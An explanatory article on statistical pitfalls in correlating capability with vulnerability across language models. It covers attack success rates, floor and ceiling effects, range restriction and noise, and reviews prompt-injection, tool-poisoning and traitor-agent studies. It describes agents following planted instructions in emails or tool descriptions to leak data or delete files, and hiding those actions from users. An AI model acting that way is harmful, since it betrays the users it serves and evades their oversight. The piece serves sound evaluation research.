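# Statistical pitfalls in correlating AI capability with vulnerability to misuse across models

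## What a correlation between capability and vulnerability measures

People who study the misuse of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) often score each model on capability, meaning general competence at tasks like answering science questions, and on susceptibility, meaning how easily someone can get the model to serve a harmful purpose. With scores for a dozen or more models, they can compute a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how far the two scores rise and fall together. A positive correlation seems to mean that more capable models are easier to misuse, and a negative one that they are harder to misuse. Researchers also call susceptibility "vulnerability" and its opposite "robustness". The sign of the correlation depends on which of these they score, so the same data can give a positive correlation in one paper and a negative one in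 another.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Sometimes the attacker is the user, and the attack is a jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past a system's safeguards. If it works, the model provides material it would normally refuse.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read while working for an innocent user. This matters most for agents, models that can act through tools such as a mailbox or code editor, because an agent that follows the planted instructions can leak data or spend money without the user noticing.

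### The attack success rate

The usual measure of susceptibility is the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. If 13 of 50 attempts on a model succeed, its rate is 26 percent. It is harder to decide what counts as a success and what counts as an attempt.

Jailbreak success has no standard definition. Maple and colleagues, trying to reproduce published rates, found that some studies count any response that does not explicitly refuse, some require a real attempt at the request, and some require a response that achieves the harmful goal. A garbled, useless answer meets the first definition but not the last. A second language model often judges the responses, and its errors can distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Attacks succeed half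 the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. But its mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly missed successes on the other, so the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions that would hijack agents built on 13 models. The paper counts every chat as an attempt, so 8,648 successes in 271,588 chats give an overall rate of 3.2 percent. But participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attacks, and dividing by that number gives 12.8 percent.

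Other studies give the attacker several tries at each harmful request and count the request as a success if any try works. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to a published study that allowed 392 tries and find that a model with *p* = 0.01 would score 98 percent. The same model would score 1 percent if the attacker had only one try per request. Using the same convention for every model in a plot removes this problem, but it does not correct for a judge that errs differently on different models.

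### Capability scores

The simplest capability score is the percentage of correct answers on one benchmark. GPQA, a common choice, consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer by searching the web; MMLU-Pro covers a broader range of knowledge and reasoning. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that such a percentage is an inference rather than a direct measurement, and that it rests on assumptions evaluators rarely state. Plain averaging treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, lets questions differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate strong candidates from weak ones. Under it, two AI models with the same percentage correct can receive different ability estimates.

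The alternative is to combine several benchmarks, usually through their first principal component. The recipe starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The analyst rescales each column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark dominates merely because its scores are more spread out. Then the analyst finds the set of weights, with squares adding up to 1, whose weighted sum of the columns spreads the models out as far as possible. Model *i*'s capability score is that weighted sum:

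score*ᵢ* = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*_b*z*_ib

where *z*ᵢ₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and *b* is the number of benchmarks. When every benchmark correlates positively with every other, all the weights have the same sign and the score behaves much like an average.

A single capability score can capture most of the variation in benchmark results, but some of what it leaves out is not noise. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first principal component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance across twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning or effort setting). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis in which the second component corresponded to strong coding combined with poor vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. In a study of attacks on coding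 agents, a difference like that could plausibly matter as much as the general score.

### Correlation on five models

Here are five imaginary models.

| Model | Capability (% correct) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 4 |
| C | 60 | 10 |
| D | 70 | 8 |
| E | 80 | 26 |

Pearson's *r* measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The average capability is 60 and the average success rate is 10. Each model's difference from the first average is multiplied by its difference from the second, and the products add up to 160 + 60 + 0 − 20 + 320 = 520, with more than half coming from model E. The largest total possible with this much spread is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(1000 × 360) = 600. Dividing 520 by 600 gives *r* = 0.87. If the table listed robustness, the percentage of attacks that failed, instead of the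 success rate, *r* would be −0.87.

Spearman's rank correlation is Pearson's correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores. Only C and D are out of order, so Spearman's correlation is 0.90. If attacks on E succeeded 60 percent of the time instead of 26, the order would not change and Spearman's correlation would stay at 0.90, but Pearson's would fall to 0.78 because the points would lie farther from a straight line.

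*R*² for a straight line fitted to two variables is *r* squared, here 0.75. It is the share of the variance in success rates that the best-fitting line accounts for. Squaring *r* is useful because a correlation of 0.3 can sound respectable, although its *R*² is only 0.09.

None of these figures measures how steep the line is. In the table, ten more points of capability go with about five more points of attack success. Halving every success rate would make the line half as steep but leave *r* at 0.87. A correlation can therefore be close to 1 even when the difference in risk is too small to matter.

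### Two reasons why an attack fails

Suppose an email contains a planted instruction to find a contract in the user's mailbox and forward it to a stranger. One agent reads the instruction and ignores it. Another tries to obey, but opens the wrong folder and gives up. Both count as failures in the attack success rate, even though only the first agent resisted.

The two agents differ in propensity, the probability that a model goes along with a harmful request or planted instruction. The second one lacked ability, the probability that a model which does go along completes the harmful task. An attack needs both, so its success rate is roughly the one probability multiplied by the other. (Ability in this sense concerns a particular harmful task. Capability is general competence, and the two usually go together without being the same thing.)

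AI evaluation has long made this distinction under slightly different names. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, call a model capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried, and use "propensities" for how it tends to behave. A model may know how to guide someone towards a bioweapon and still decline to do it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that existing propensity tests often fail to separate propensity from capability when the test situations vary in difficulty. They wrote deliberately easy questions for their own tests of traits such as risk aversion, so that a wrong answer would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of skill. Propensity and capability together predicted results better than either did alone.

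An attack success rate reflects both a model's willingness to comply and its ability to complete the task. Maple and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that does nothing, which is "vacuously safe", and therefore recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores. A correlation between capability and attack success can therefore be positive because stronger models comply more readily, because they are better at completing the tasks they start, or both, and *r* alone does not show which.

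### Three questions asked of one plot

Go back to the 0.87 in the toy table. People use figures like it to answer three quite different questions.

How do today's models compare? Among A to E, the more capable models are mostly the easier ones to attack, and that is all there is to it. Chouldechova and colleagues would call this a descriptive statement, a summary of what happened with particular attacks, settings and judgments of success. It needs sound measurement and nothing more. (A buyer choosing among the five should skip the correlation altogether and read the row for each model.)

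A correlation between capability and susceptibility can be used to predict the next model's susceptibility. If a developer is about to release model F, with a capability of 90, extending the line gives a predicted success rate of about 26 percent. This forecast depends on the assumption that F comes from the same process as the other five models, including how developers decide what to release. It does not require capability to cause robustness. If developers have been improving safety training over the same years in which they made models more capable, capability will keep predicting robustness for as long as both trends last. Many characteristics of models do change together over time. In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half the variance in the leading capability factor (*R*² = 0.505), and later models also have newer data, algorithms and training methods.

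The third question is whether raising a model's capability, and changing nothing else, would cause its susceptibility to change. The trends that were harmless for prediction are a serious problem here. If the company behind A and B builds small models and trains them hard against attacks, while the company behind E builds large ones and doesn't, that alone could produce the pattern in the table, even if capability had no effect. The company would then be a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate without either affecting the other.

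*Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, describes a proper test, which would give models of different sizes the same complete post-training with the same data. The researchers could not afford this, so they compared three of Meta's Llama models, assuming that models in one series have had similar training. They acknowledged that this comparison was a proxy.

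A scatter plot of released models bears most directly on the first question, which the fewest people are worried about. A regulator wondering whether next year's models will need tighter controls is asking the second, and a laboratory wondering whether scaling alone will fix the problem is asking the third.

### *Safetywashing* and the studies since

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the first broad survey of such correlations, though only a small part of it concerns attackers. Ren and colleagues suspected that many benchmarks labeled as safety benchmarks mostly measure general competence. If so, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

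To check, they built a composite capability score of the kind described above from twelve benchmarks, ranging from commonsense puzzles to medical questions. They analysed 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models (models not yet trained to be assistants). For the chat models, the first principal component captured 70.8 percent of the variance. They then scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, reporting failed attacks instead of successful ones, and computed Spearman's correlation with capability. They regarded any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.675.

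Correlations with capability varied widely across benchmarks for social bias. The correlation was 0.77 on the half of BBQ where the passage settles the right answer, 0.29 on CrowS-Pairs, which measures stereotyped preferences in language models, and −0.37 on the half of BBQ where the passage leaves the answer open. The two halves of BBQ gave opposite signs because the half with the answer in the text is close to a reading comprehension test. BBQ includes that half for comparison with the other.

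For jailbreaks, the correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.43 across three sets of attacks. Higher scores meant safer models, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to be easier to jailbreak. Ren and colleagues also looked at a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which comes closer to measuring ability without propensity. Those correlations ranged from −0.81 to −0.88. A model's capability rank therefore predicted its rank in hazardous knowledge much more closely than its rank in jailbreak resistance.

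Ren and colleagues used their strong correlations to make a forecast. They reasoned that if a real safety property rises with capability, more capable models will probably have more of it, and safety researchers might do better to work on something else. That inference seems fair for something like the easy half of BBQ, where a better reader would clearly do better. The jailbreak correlations give much weaker support for a forecast. They are weak, they come from chat models and attacks available by 2024, and the study compared finished models from many developers rather than varying capability while holding training fixed.

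Researchers have since turned to agents, measuring how often planted instructions succeed against models that use tools, read web pages or rank documents. They have reached three different conclusions. *Meta-SecAlign* reports that more capable models are more vulnerable, as does *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which uses size as a proxy for capability. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) instead found that the smallest models were the most susceptible. Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship, and *INFUSE* (2026) similarly reports that newer or more capable models are not consistently more robust.

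## Weak models that cannot carry out the attack

Studies of agents may disagree about how capability relates to susceptibility partly because some include more weak models than others. An agent that cannot find the right file cannot leak it, even if it does not resist the attack, so attacks on it nearly always fail. The resulting cluster of scores at the bottom of the scale is called a floor effect, and here it does not reflect resistance.

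### Success can rise while propensity falls

For one model and one harmful task,

attack success rate = propensity × ability

Over many tasks, multiplying a model's average compliance rate by its average success rate when it complies gives only an approximate overall success rate. If the model refuses the harmful tasks it is good at and complies with the ones it tends to fail, its overall success rate will be lower than that product.

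Take five models in rising order of capability, evenly spaced.

| Model | Propensity | Ability | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

Propensity falls by the same amount at each step, so its correlation with capability is −1. The correlation between capability and attack success depends on which models are tested. It is 0.99 for Models 1 to 3, −0.91 for Models 3 to 5, and 0.59 for all five. A researcher who tested all five would naturally conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, even though propensity falls at every step.

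Whether success rises or falls from one model to the next depends on which changes more in proportion, ability or propensity. Between Models 1 and 2, ability quadruples and propensity drops by a sixth, so success more than triples. Between Models 4 and 5, ability is already near its maximum and rises by only about 6 percent, while propensity drops by a third, so success falls. Success therefore tends to rise with capability among the weakest models in a sample, because they still have a lot of ability to gain.

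Ability cannot exceed 1, so propensity must be at least as high as the success rate. A success rate of 0.95 therefore means that propensity is between 0.95 and 1. A rate of 0.06 is consistent with any propensity from 0.06 to 1, so low rates are much harder to interpret than high ones.

### Clumsiness in real benchmarks

*AgentDojo* (2024) is a benchmark of 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases for agents that handle tasks such as travel bookings and workplace chat. Across ten models, those that did better on the user tasks without an attack also tended to be easier to attack. *AgentDojo* calls this potentially unsurprising, since weak models often fail at the attacker's task even after the prompt injection has worked.

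It also scored the same agents on whether they still finished the user's task during an attack, and by that measure the more capable agents were more robust. A weak agent that fails at both the attacker's task and the user's looks robust when scored on the first and vulnerable when scored on the second. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, includes an example of weakness looking like vulnerability. Models had to repeat or capitalise text and ignore any instruction inside it. Performance improved with size at first and then got worse. The smallest models apparently scored badly because they could not even copy the text.

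A low attack success rate is stronger evidence that a model tends not to follow an attacker's instructions when the model has shown that it can do comparable work. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, succeeded only 4.2 percent of the time on the easiest AgentDojo tasks, but the model also finished only 25 percent of its users' tasks during those attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, and the model completed 89.5 percent of user tasks when there was no attack. Low propensity is therefore a much more likely explanation than low capability for the DeepSeek result, while either could explain the Llama result.

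Whether a model can carry out an attack also depends on the software around it. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in 12 set-ups, nearly all of which were frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The attacks were instructions planted mostly in the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool does. In nine of the set-ups, between 23 and 26 percent of attacks succeeded. In the framework AG2, only 4.6 percent did, because AG2 rarely carried out the outgoing calls, even though the models still requested them. Another framework, Pydantic AI, rejected some of the malicious tools before any model saw them, and the study counted 250 of these cases as resisted attacks.

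### Poisoned tool descriptions

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) also studied poisoned tool descriptions and concluded that the most capable models are often the most vulnerable. They tested eight models on 32 cases, running each case five times, for 160 runs per model. In every run, a user asked for something harmless, such as a document summary, while the description of an available tool contained a malicious instruction. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if they found its physical trace in the test environment, such as a new file or server log entry.

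The table gives their overall results in percent, with two of the six risk categories.

| Model | Attack success | User tasks completed | Command execution attacks | File abuse attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 98.0 | 96.0 | 98 | 96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0 | 96.0 | 98 | 65 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.7 | 92.5 | 96 | 64 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 | 95.3 | 81 | 65 |
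| DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 91.8 | 96 | 65 |
| QwQ 32B | 81.7 | 97.7 | 64 | 62 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.3 | 98.0 | 15 | 96 |

Liu and colleagues report that the five most capable models carried out the malicious instruction in over 89 percent of cases. They attribute this to diligence, since a model that follows instructions carefully will also follow planted ones. According to the paper, less capable models such as Qwen3 32B sometimes "failed safely" because they could not complete the several steps the attack required.

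The data only partly fit the floor explanation, that weak models appear resistant because they cannot carry out the attack. Attacks that involved running commands succeeded against Qwen3 only 15 percent of the time. But file abuse attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time, far more often than against either Claude model or either DeepSeek model, and attacks in two further categories succeeded 96 and 98 percent of the time. Qwen3 also finished 98 percent of its users' tasks. Those tasks were easy, so the commands may still have been too hard for it, or it may have recognised them as dangerous and not run them. Testing whether Qwen3 can perform a harmless action of the same difficulty when the user openly asks for it would help show which, but the paper reports no such test.

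The capability side of the comparison is thinner still. The paper gives no independent capability score, and its five "most capable" models turn out to be exactly the five with the highest attack success. The nearest thing to a measure of competence is the share of user tasks completed. Across the eight models, its correlation with attack success works out at 0.05. (This is not good evidence of no relationship either. Every model completed more than 90 percent of the user tasks, so there was hardly any variation to correlate with.)

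For the top five models, propensity must have been at least about 0.89 in these tests. For Qwen3 it could have been anything from 0.72 to 1, so its propensity may have been as high as the other models' and its ability to finish the attack lower. Attacks on the top five usually ended in completed harm, but these results are not enough to rank the eight models by propensity. The exact figures also call for some caution, because DeepSeek V3's reported average of 84.8 percent over the six risk categories is hard to reconcile with its reported 93.8 and 99.7 percent on the two types of poisoning that together make up the test.

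In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about capable models using 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings. They also recorded how attacks failed. Outright refusals were rare, below 3 percent even for the model that refused most. Usually the agent did only what the user had asked. It may have resisted the planted instruction without saying so, or it may have failed to understand it. In another 18.9 percent of failures, the agent fell for the poisoned description but called the poisoned tool itself, when the attack required it to misuse a legitimate one. The scoring rule groups these agents with the ones that resisted. However, Wang and colleagues excluded invalid outputs from the calculation, which removes the most basic kind of inability.

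Their evidence on size is also more mixed than their conclusion suggests. They point out that Qwen3 32B was more vulnerable than Qwen3 8B, but with reasoning switched on, the success rates did not rise steadily with size: 41.8 percent for the 8B version, 27.1 percent for 14B, 58.5 percent for 32B and 50.6 percent for 235B.

DeepSeek R1 appears in all three studies of poisoned tools. Attacks on it succeeded 90 percent of the time in Liu and colleagues' study, 70.9 percent in Wang and colleagues' and 3.6 percent in Shaikh and Montaruli's. The studies used different attacks, software and scoring rules. The 3.6 percent figure could mean that R1 recognised the attacks, or that it had trouble using tools at all in that set-up. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure whether each model could finish its task without the poisoning, so it is impossible to tell from their data which explanation is right.

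Inability to carry out the attack is a poor explanation for the low attack success rates of the newest models in that study. Attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 0.4 percent of cases and against Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5 percent. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as the reason, so those attacks did not fail by accident. Both models look more like Model 5 than Model 1.

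### Plan quality and attack success

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, studied teams of agents that plan trips, assist a user, write financial articles, write software or debate a question. One agent in each team secretly works for the attacker and tries to persuade the others to take a harmful action from a list of 238, such as deleting files or impersonating someone in a message.

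A keyword rule checks whether the team's tool calls include the harmful action. In a sample of 100 runs, the rule matched human judgments 98 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a language model judge. The agents take turns as the traitor, and the main results count an action as achieved if any of them succeeds. This raises the rates because the attacker gets several tries.

Across the eight models in this test, attack success rates ranged from 40.1 percent for Qwen3 to 81.7 percent for Llama 70B. In both pairs that Nöther and colleagues single out, attacks succeeded more often against the larger model: Llama 70B (81.7 percent) compared with Llama 8B (67.6 percent), and GPT-4.1 (75.5 percent) compared with GPT-4o mini (62.4 percent). To measure capability, they had a language model rate the quality of what each model produced in these settings, such as the travel plan or the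 code. They plotted quality against attack success and found that models with better output were easier to attack. They describe this as a clear trend but give no correlation coefficient.

Rating work in the same setting is sensible, because producing a good travel plan through a team of agents takes much the same skills as making an unauthorised booking through one. A science exam would measure those skills less directly. But this overlap also makes the plot hard to interpret, because if the quality rating tracks ability, the product model predicts an upward slope even when all the AI models have the same propensity.

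The traitor also runs on the same model as its victims. A more capable model makes a more persuasive traitor, so attack success also depends on a third factor, the attacker's skill. The paper's other experiments give some idea of how much this matters, since they use a fixed text for every model. Llama 70B was 14 percentage points more vulnerable than Llama 8B when there was a traitor, 12 points more when the fixed text followed the user's request, and 3 points more when it came from a corrupted tool. The traitor's skill may therefore explain some of the 14-point gap, but it is difficult to say how much, because the three attacks differ in other ways and the corrupted-tool test leaves out the debates.

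The study's keyword rule cannot distinguish propensity from ability, because it registers only whether the harmful call happened. Some results suggest, though, that the small models were not at a floor in every scenario. On the software team, Llama 8B reached 89.7 percent, slightly above Llama 70B's 84.8 percent. As a personal assistant, Llama 8B reached 48.3 percent and Llama 70B reached 70.1 percent, a gap that might reflect the smaller model's weaker ability or its better resistance. Qwen3 had the lowest overall rate of the eight models but the highest rate for travel planning, 94.6 percent.

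### When nearly every attack succeeds

The same kind of distortion occurs at the top of the scale, where it is called a ceiling effect. Suppose a mild attack succeeds against three models 50, 73 and 88 percent of the time, and a much stronger attack raises the rates to 98.2, 99.3 and 99.8 percent. The gap between the least and most vulnerable models shrinks from 38 points to less than 2, even though the models are as different as they were before.

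With 50 attempts per model, the expected numbers of successes under the strong attack are 49.1, 49.7 and 49.9. The first and last models will both score 50 out of 50 more than a third of the time. Any correlation between these scores and capability will be largely due to chance, and a researcher could easily conclude that capability makes no difference.

Liu and colleagues' data show a ceiling like this. They compared new malicious tools with familiar tools that an attacker had altered. With the new tools, success rates for GPT-4o, Gemini, the two Claude models and the two DeepSeek models ranged from 81.3 to 99.7 percent. With the altered tools, all six models were at 99.7 or 99.8 percent, so a study that used only those tools would have found almost no difference between the models.

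### Log-odds and Tobit regression

When a scale compresses differences near its ends, the simplest standard correction is to replace each success rate *p* with its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). In the ceiling example, the three models have log-odds of 0, 1 and 2 under the mild attack and 4, 5 and 6 under the strong one, so the gaps between them are the same under both attacks. The log-odds of 0 or 100 percent are infinite, so analysts usually fit a logistic regression to the counts of successes and failures. But if two models both score 50 out of 50, neither the regression nor any change of scale can show which is more susceptible.

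For Models 1 to 5, converting the rates to log-odds makes the problem slightly worse. The correlation with capability rises from 0.59 to 0.65 because log-odds widen the gap between Model 1's very low rate and the others. Spearman's correlation stays at 0.30 because the conversion doesn't change the order of the models.

Censored regression is for scores that have hit a limit exactly. Its best-known form, Tobit regression, takes its name from the economist James Tobin. It assumes that each model has a hidden score with no limits:

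*y*\* = *a* + *b* × capability + random error

The researcher sees *y*\* when it is above zero, and sees 0 otherwise. Say five evenly spaced models have hidden scores of −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. The visible scores are then 0, 0, 0, 10 and 20, and an ordinary straight line fitted to them rises by 5 points per model, half the true slope. Tobit regression fits scores above zero as usual but treats a zero only as evidence that the hidden score was at or below zero, so it can recover a slope close to 10. Adding a second limit at 100 percent handles a ceiling in the same way.

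Tobit regression gives the same line as ordinary regression for Models 1 to 5, because none of their success rates is at the limits of 0 or 1. Model 1's rate is low because one of its two factors is small, which the method cannot detect.

Even when there are real zeros, Tobit regression cannot identify their cause. A model that refuses every attack and a model that always obeys but never finishes the task both have a success rate of 0. If their capability scores are equal, Tobit regression treats them identically, so the obedient model's failures count as evidence of low susceptibility. Log-odds have the same problem. A single success rate cannot separate a model's willingness to carry out the attack from its ability to do so. That requires a second measurement, such as whether the model attempted the harmful task.

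### If only completed harm matters

Someone concerned with risk might argue that the separation is unnecessary. If a bank's assistant tries to send money to a thief and fails, the bank still has the money. On this view, the attack success rate is already the right measure, and a weak model's failures are real protection, whatever causes them. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for web agents, calls this "security through incompetence". The floor would then distort only claims about propensity, such as the claim that capable models are more gullible.

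This seems right as a description of present risk. Attacks succeed 6 percent of the time on Model 1 and 28 percent on Model 3, and it makes no difference to the victims that Model 1 complied more often.

"Completed" needs a definition, though. Shaikh and Montaruli counted 22.9 percent of their attacks as successful, but they verified that a secret had reached the attacker in only 2.8 percent. Much of the difference comes from the test setup, because in about half of the successful cases the agent called a tool on the attacker's own server that recorded the call and returned a dummy answer without sending anything on. Many of those calls might have done the damage if the tool had worked.

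Protection that comes from incompetence is also likely to fade as models improve. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate a computer and found that they attempted the attacker's task up to 92.5 percent of the time, often without finishing it. In the paper's more realistic test, where agents had to find their own way to the planted instruction, attacks still succeeded 83 percent of the time against Claude 4.5 Opus and 50 percent of the time against the stronger Claude 4.6 Opus. The drop is unlikely to be due to a loss of ability, and the paper mentions that the newer model had better defences against prompt injection.

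The floor therefore matters for forecasts even if propensity itself is not of interest. A regulator who had seen only Models 1 to 3 and extended the straight line through their success rates would predict 0.40 for Model 4 and 0.51 for Model 5. The actual rates are 0.27 and 0.19, because ability is approaching its maximum while propensity is still falling.

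## Narrow samples, noisy scores and few independent models

Researchers can avoid a floor by testing only strong models, which can all carry out the attack. But strong models tend to have similar capability scores. If capability hardly varies within a sample, it cannot account for much of the sample's variation in attack success, even if it matters a lot across models in general. Statisticians call this problem range restriction.

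### What a narrow sample does to a correlation

Suppose that capability and attack success have a correlation ρ of −0.6 across every model of interest, so that stronger models are clearly harder to attack. A researcher tests only the best models. Let *u* be the standard deviation of capability in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the whole population. The researcher should then expect a correlation of

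*r* = ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²)

If capability scores have a standard deviation of 20 points in the population and 8 points in the sample, *u* is 0.4. The numerator is −0.24 and the denominator is √0.6976, or about 0.835, so *r* is about −0.29. *R*² falls from 0.36 in the population to 0.08 in the sample.

The formula assumes that the sample and the population have the same line relating attack success to capability and the same scatter around that line. With both variables rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 in the population, the line accounts for ρ² = 0.36 of the variance in attack success and the scatter for the other 0.64. In the narrow sample, the line accounts for only 0.36 × 0.16 = 0.058, while the scatter still contributes 0.64. The slope is unchanged, which is a good reason to report it alongside *r*.

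| *u* | Expected *r* when ρ = −0.6 | *R*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | −0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | −0.51 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | −0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | −0.29 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.02 |

The top row shows the opposite error. A researcher who deliberately picks mostly very small and very large models gets a sample that is more spread out than the population, which makes the correlation too strong.

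Solving the formula for ρ gives a correction:

ρ = *r* / √(*r*² + *u*²(1 − *r*²))

One of the correction's three assumptions is that the relation is a straight line across the whole population, including the part that the researcher did not sample. The five imaginary models in the previous section violate this assumption, because their attack success rose and then fell with capability. Models 3 to 5 have a correlation of −0.91, from which the correction estimates about −0.97 for all five models. The true figure is +0.59.

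The correction also requires the scatter around the line to be equally wide everywhere. That is doubtful for attack success rates, because rates near 0 or 100 percent have little room to vary. If the tested models lie closer to the line than the rest, the correction will exaggerate ρ.

Finally, the formula applies only if capability alone determined which models entered the sample. That condition fails if developers also hold back models that are easy to attack.

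Even when all three assumptions hold, the analyst still has to choose a population. Capability varies by different amounts among all models released this year, all downloadable models, and all models a laboratory might train next. Each population gives a different *u*, and therefore a different corrected correlation from the same data.

### Benchmarks that stop agreeing at the top

Developers of a new capability benchmark often validate it by showing that it ranks models much as an established one does. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) used results on dozens of benchmarks and more than 200 models to show how a narrow selection of models affects this agreement.

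They mainly used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Agreement was fairly high when they drew models at random. It was lower when they drew consecutively ranked models, such as the third to the seventh, and the gap grew as the sets got smaller. Agreement also fell as they narrowed the set to the best models, and benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three.

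Small samples gave unstable results too. With a handful of models, the standard deviation of tau across random sets approached 0.25. Agreement between Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, and a conversation test called MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models the researchers included. They recommend using at least 10 models, drawing them at random from the full range, and reporting agreement for both narrow and wide groups.

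*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* later reported uniformly high correlations in performance among 89 benchmarks across 32 models. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because benchmarks can correlate strongly across 32 models and still rank the best five differently.

The result from Perlitz and colleagues also applies to research on attacks, although they did not study attacks themselves. Two capability benchmarks presumably have more in common with each other than either has with an attack success rate. If even those benchmarks rank the best models differently, we should expect a weak correlation between capability and vulnerability among those models, whether or not the two are related across a wider range of models.

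Their results also suggest caution in comparing coefficients between papers. On the same data, Pearson's correlation was typically about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau, so a paper reporting a Pearson correlation of 0.7 and another reporting a tau of 0.5 may have found equally strong associations.

### Noise in both scores

Adjacent models disagree partly because benchmark scores are noisy, and noise is more likely to reverse a small difference than a large one. Noise weakens a correlation even in a sample of full width. If the random errors in the two scores are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then

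observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of capability × reliability of attack success)

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between models. It ranges from 0 for random numbers to 1 for scores with no noise.

Suppose that models' true attack success rates average 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a researcher makes 50 attempts on each model. Chance adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so the measured success rates have a reliability of 25 / (25 + 17.5), or about 0.59. If capability scores have a reliability of 0.95 and the true correlation is −0.6, the expected observed correlation is −0.6 × √(0.95 × 0.59), or about −0.45. Making 500 attempts on each model would raise the reliability of the success rates to about 0.935 and strengthen the expected correlation to about −0.57.

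Noise matters more in a narrow sample, because the models differ less in real capability while the measurement errors stay as large. If the spread of real capability shrinks to 0.4 of its original size, a reliability of 0.95 falls to about 0.75. The correlation of −0.29 from the range restriction example then becomes −0.25, before allowing for any noise in the attack success rates.

More attempts reduce the noise that comes from luck, but they don't correct for a judge that makes different mistakes on different models, or for a capability benchmark that measures something slightly different from the competence that matters. Perlitz and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had a tau of 0.87 with MT-Bench but only 0.36 with a popular leaderboard for open models, though a researcher might reasonably use any of the three as a general capability score. They recommend combining several benchmarks,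 which cut the variability of agreement by about 30 percent in their tests.

### The 2026 prompt injection competition

The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe drew about 272,000 attempts but covered only 13 models. Participants attacked agents in 41 scenarios in which the agent called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. They did not know which model they were attacking. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and also hide this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the agent's final message. (Success therefore required more than compliance. An agent that carried out the planted instruction and then told the user about it counted as having withstood the attack.)

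Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rate was 4.8 percent for tool-using agents, 3.1 percent for computer use and 2.5 percent for coding.

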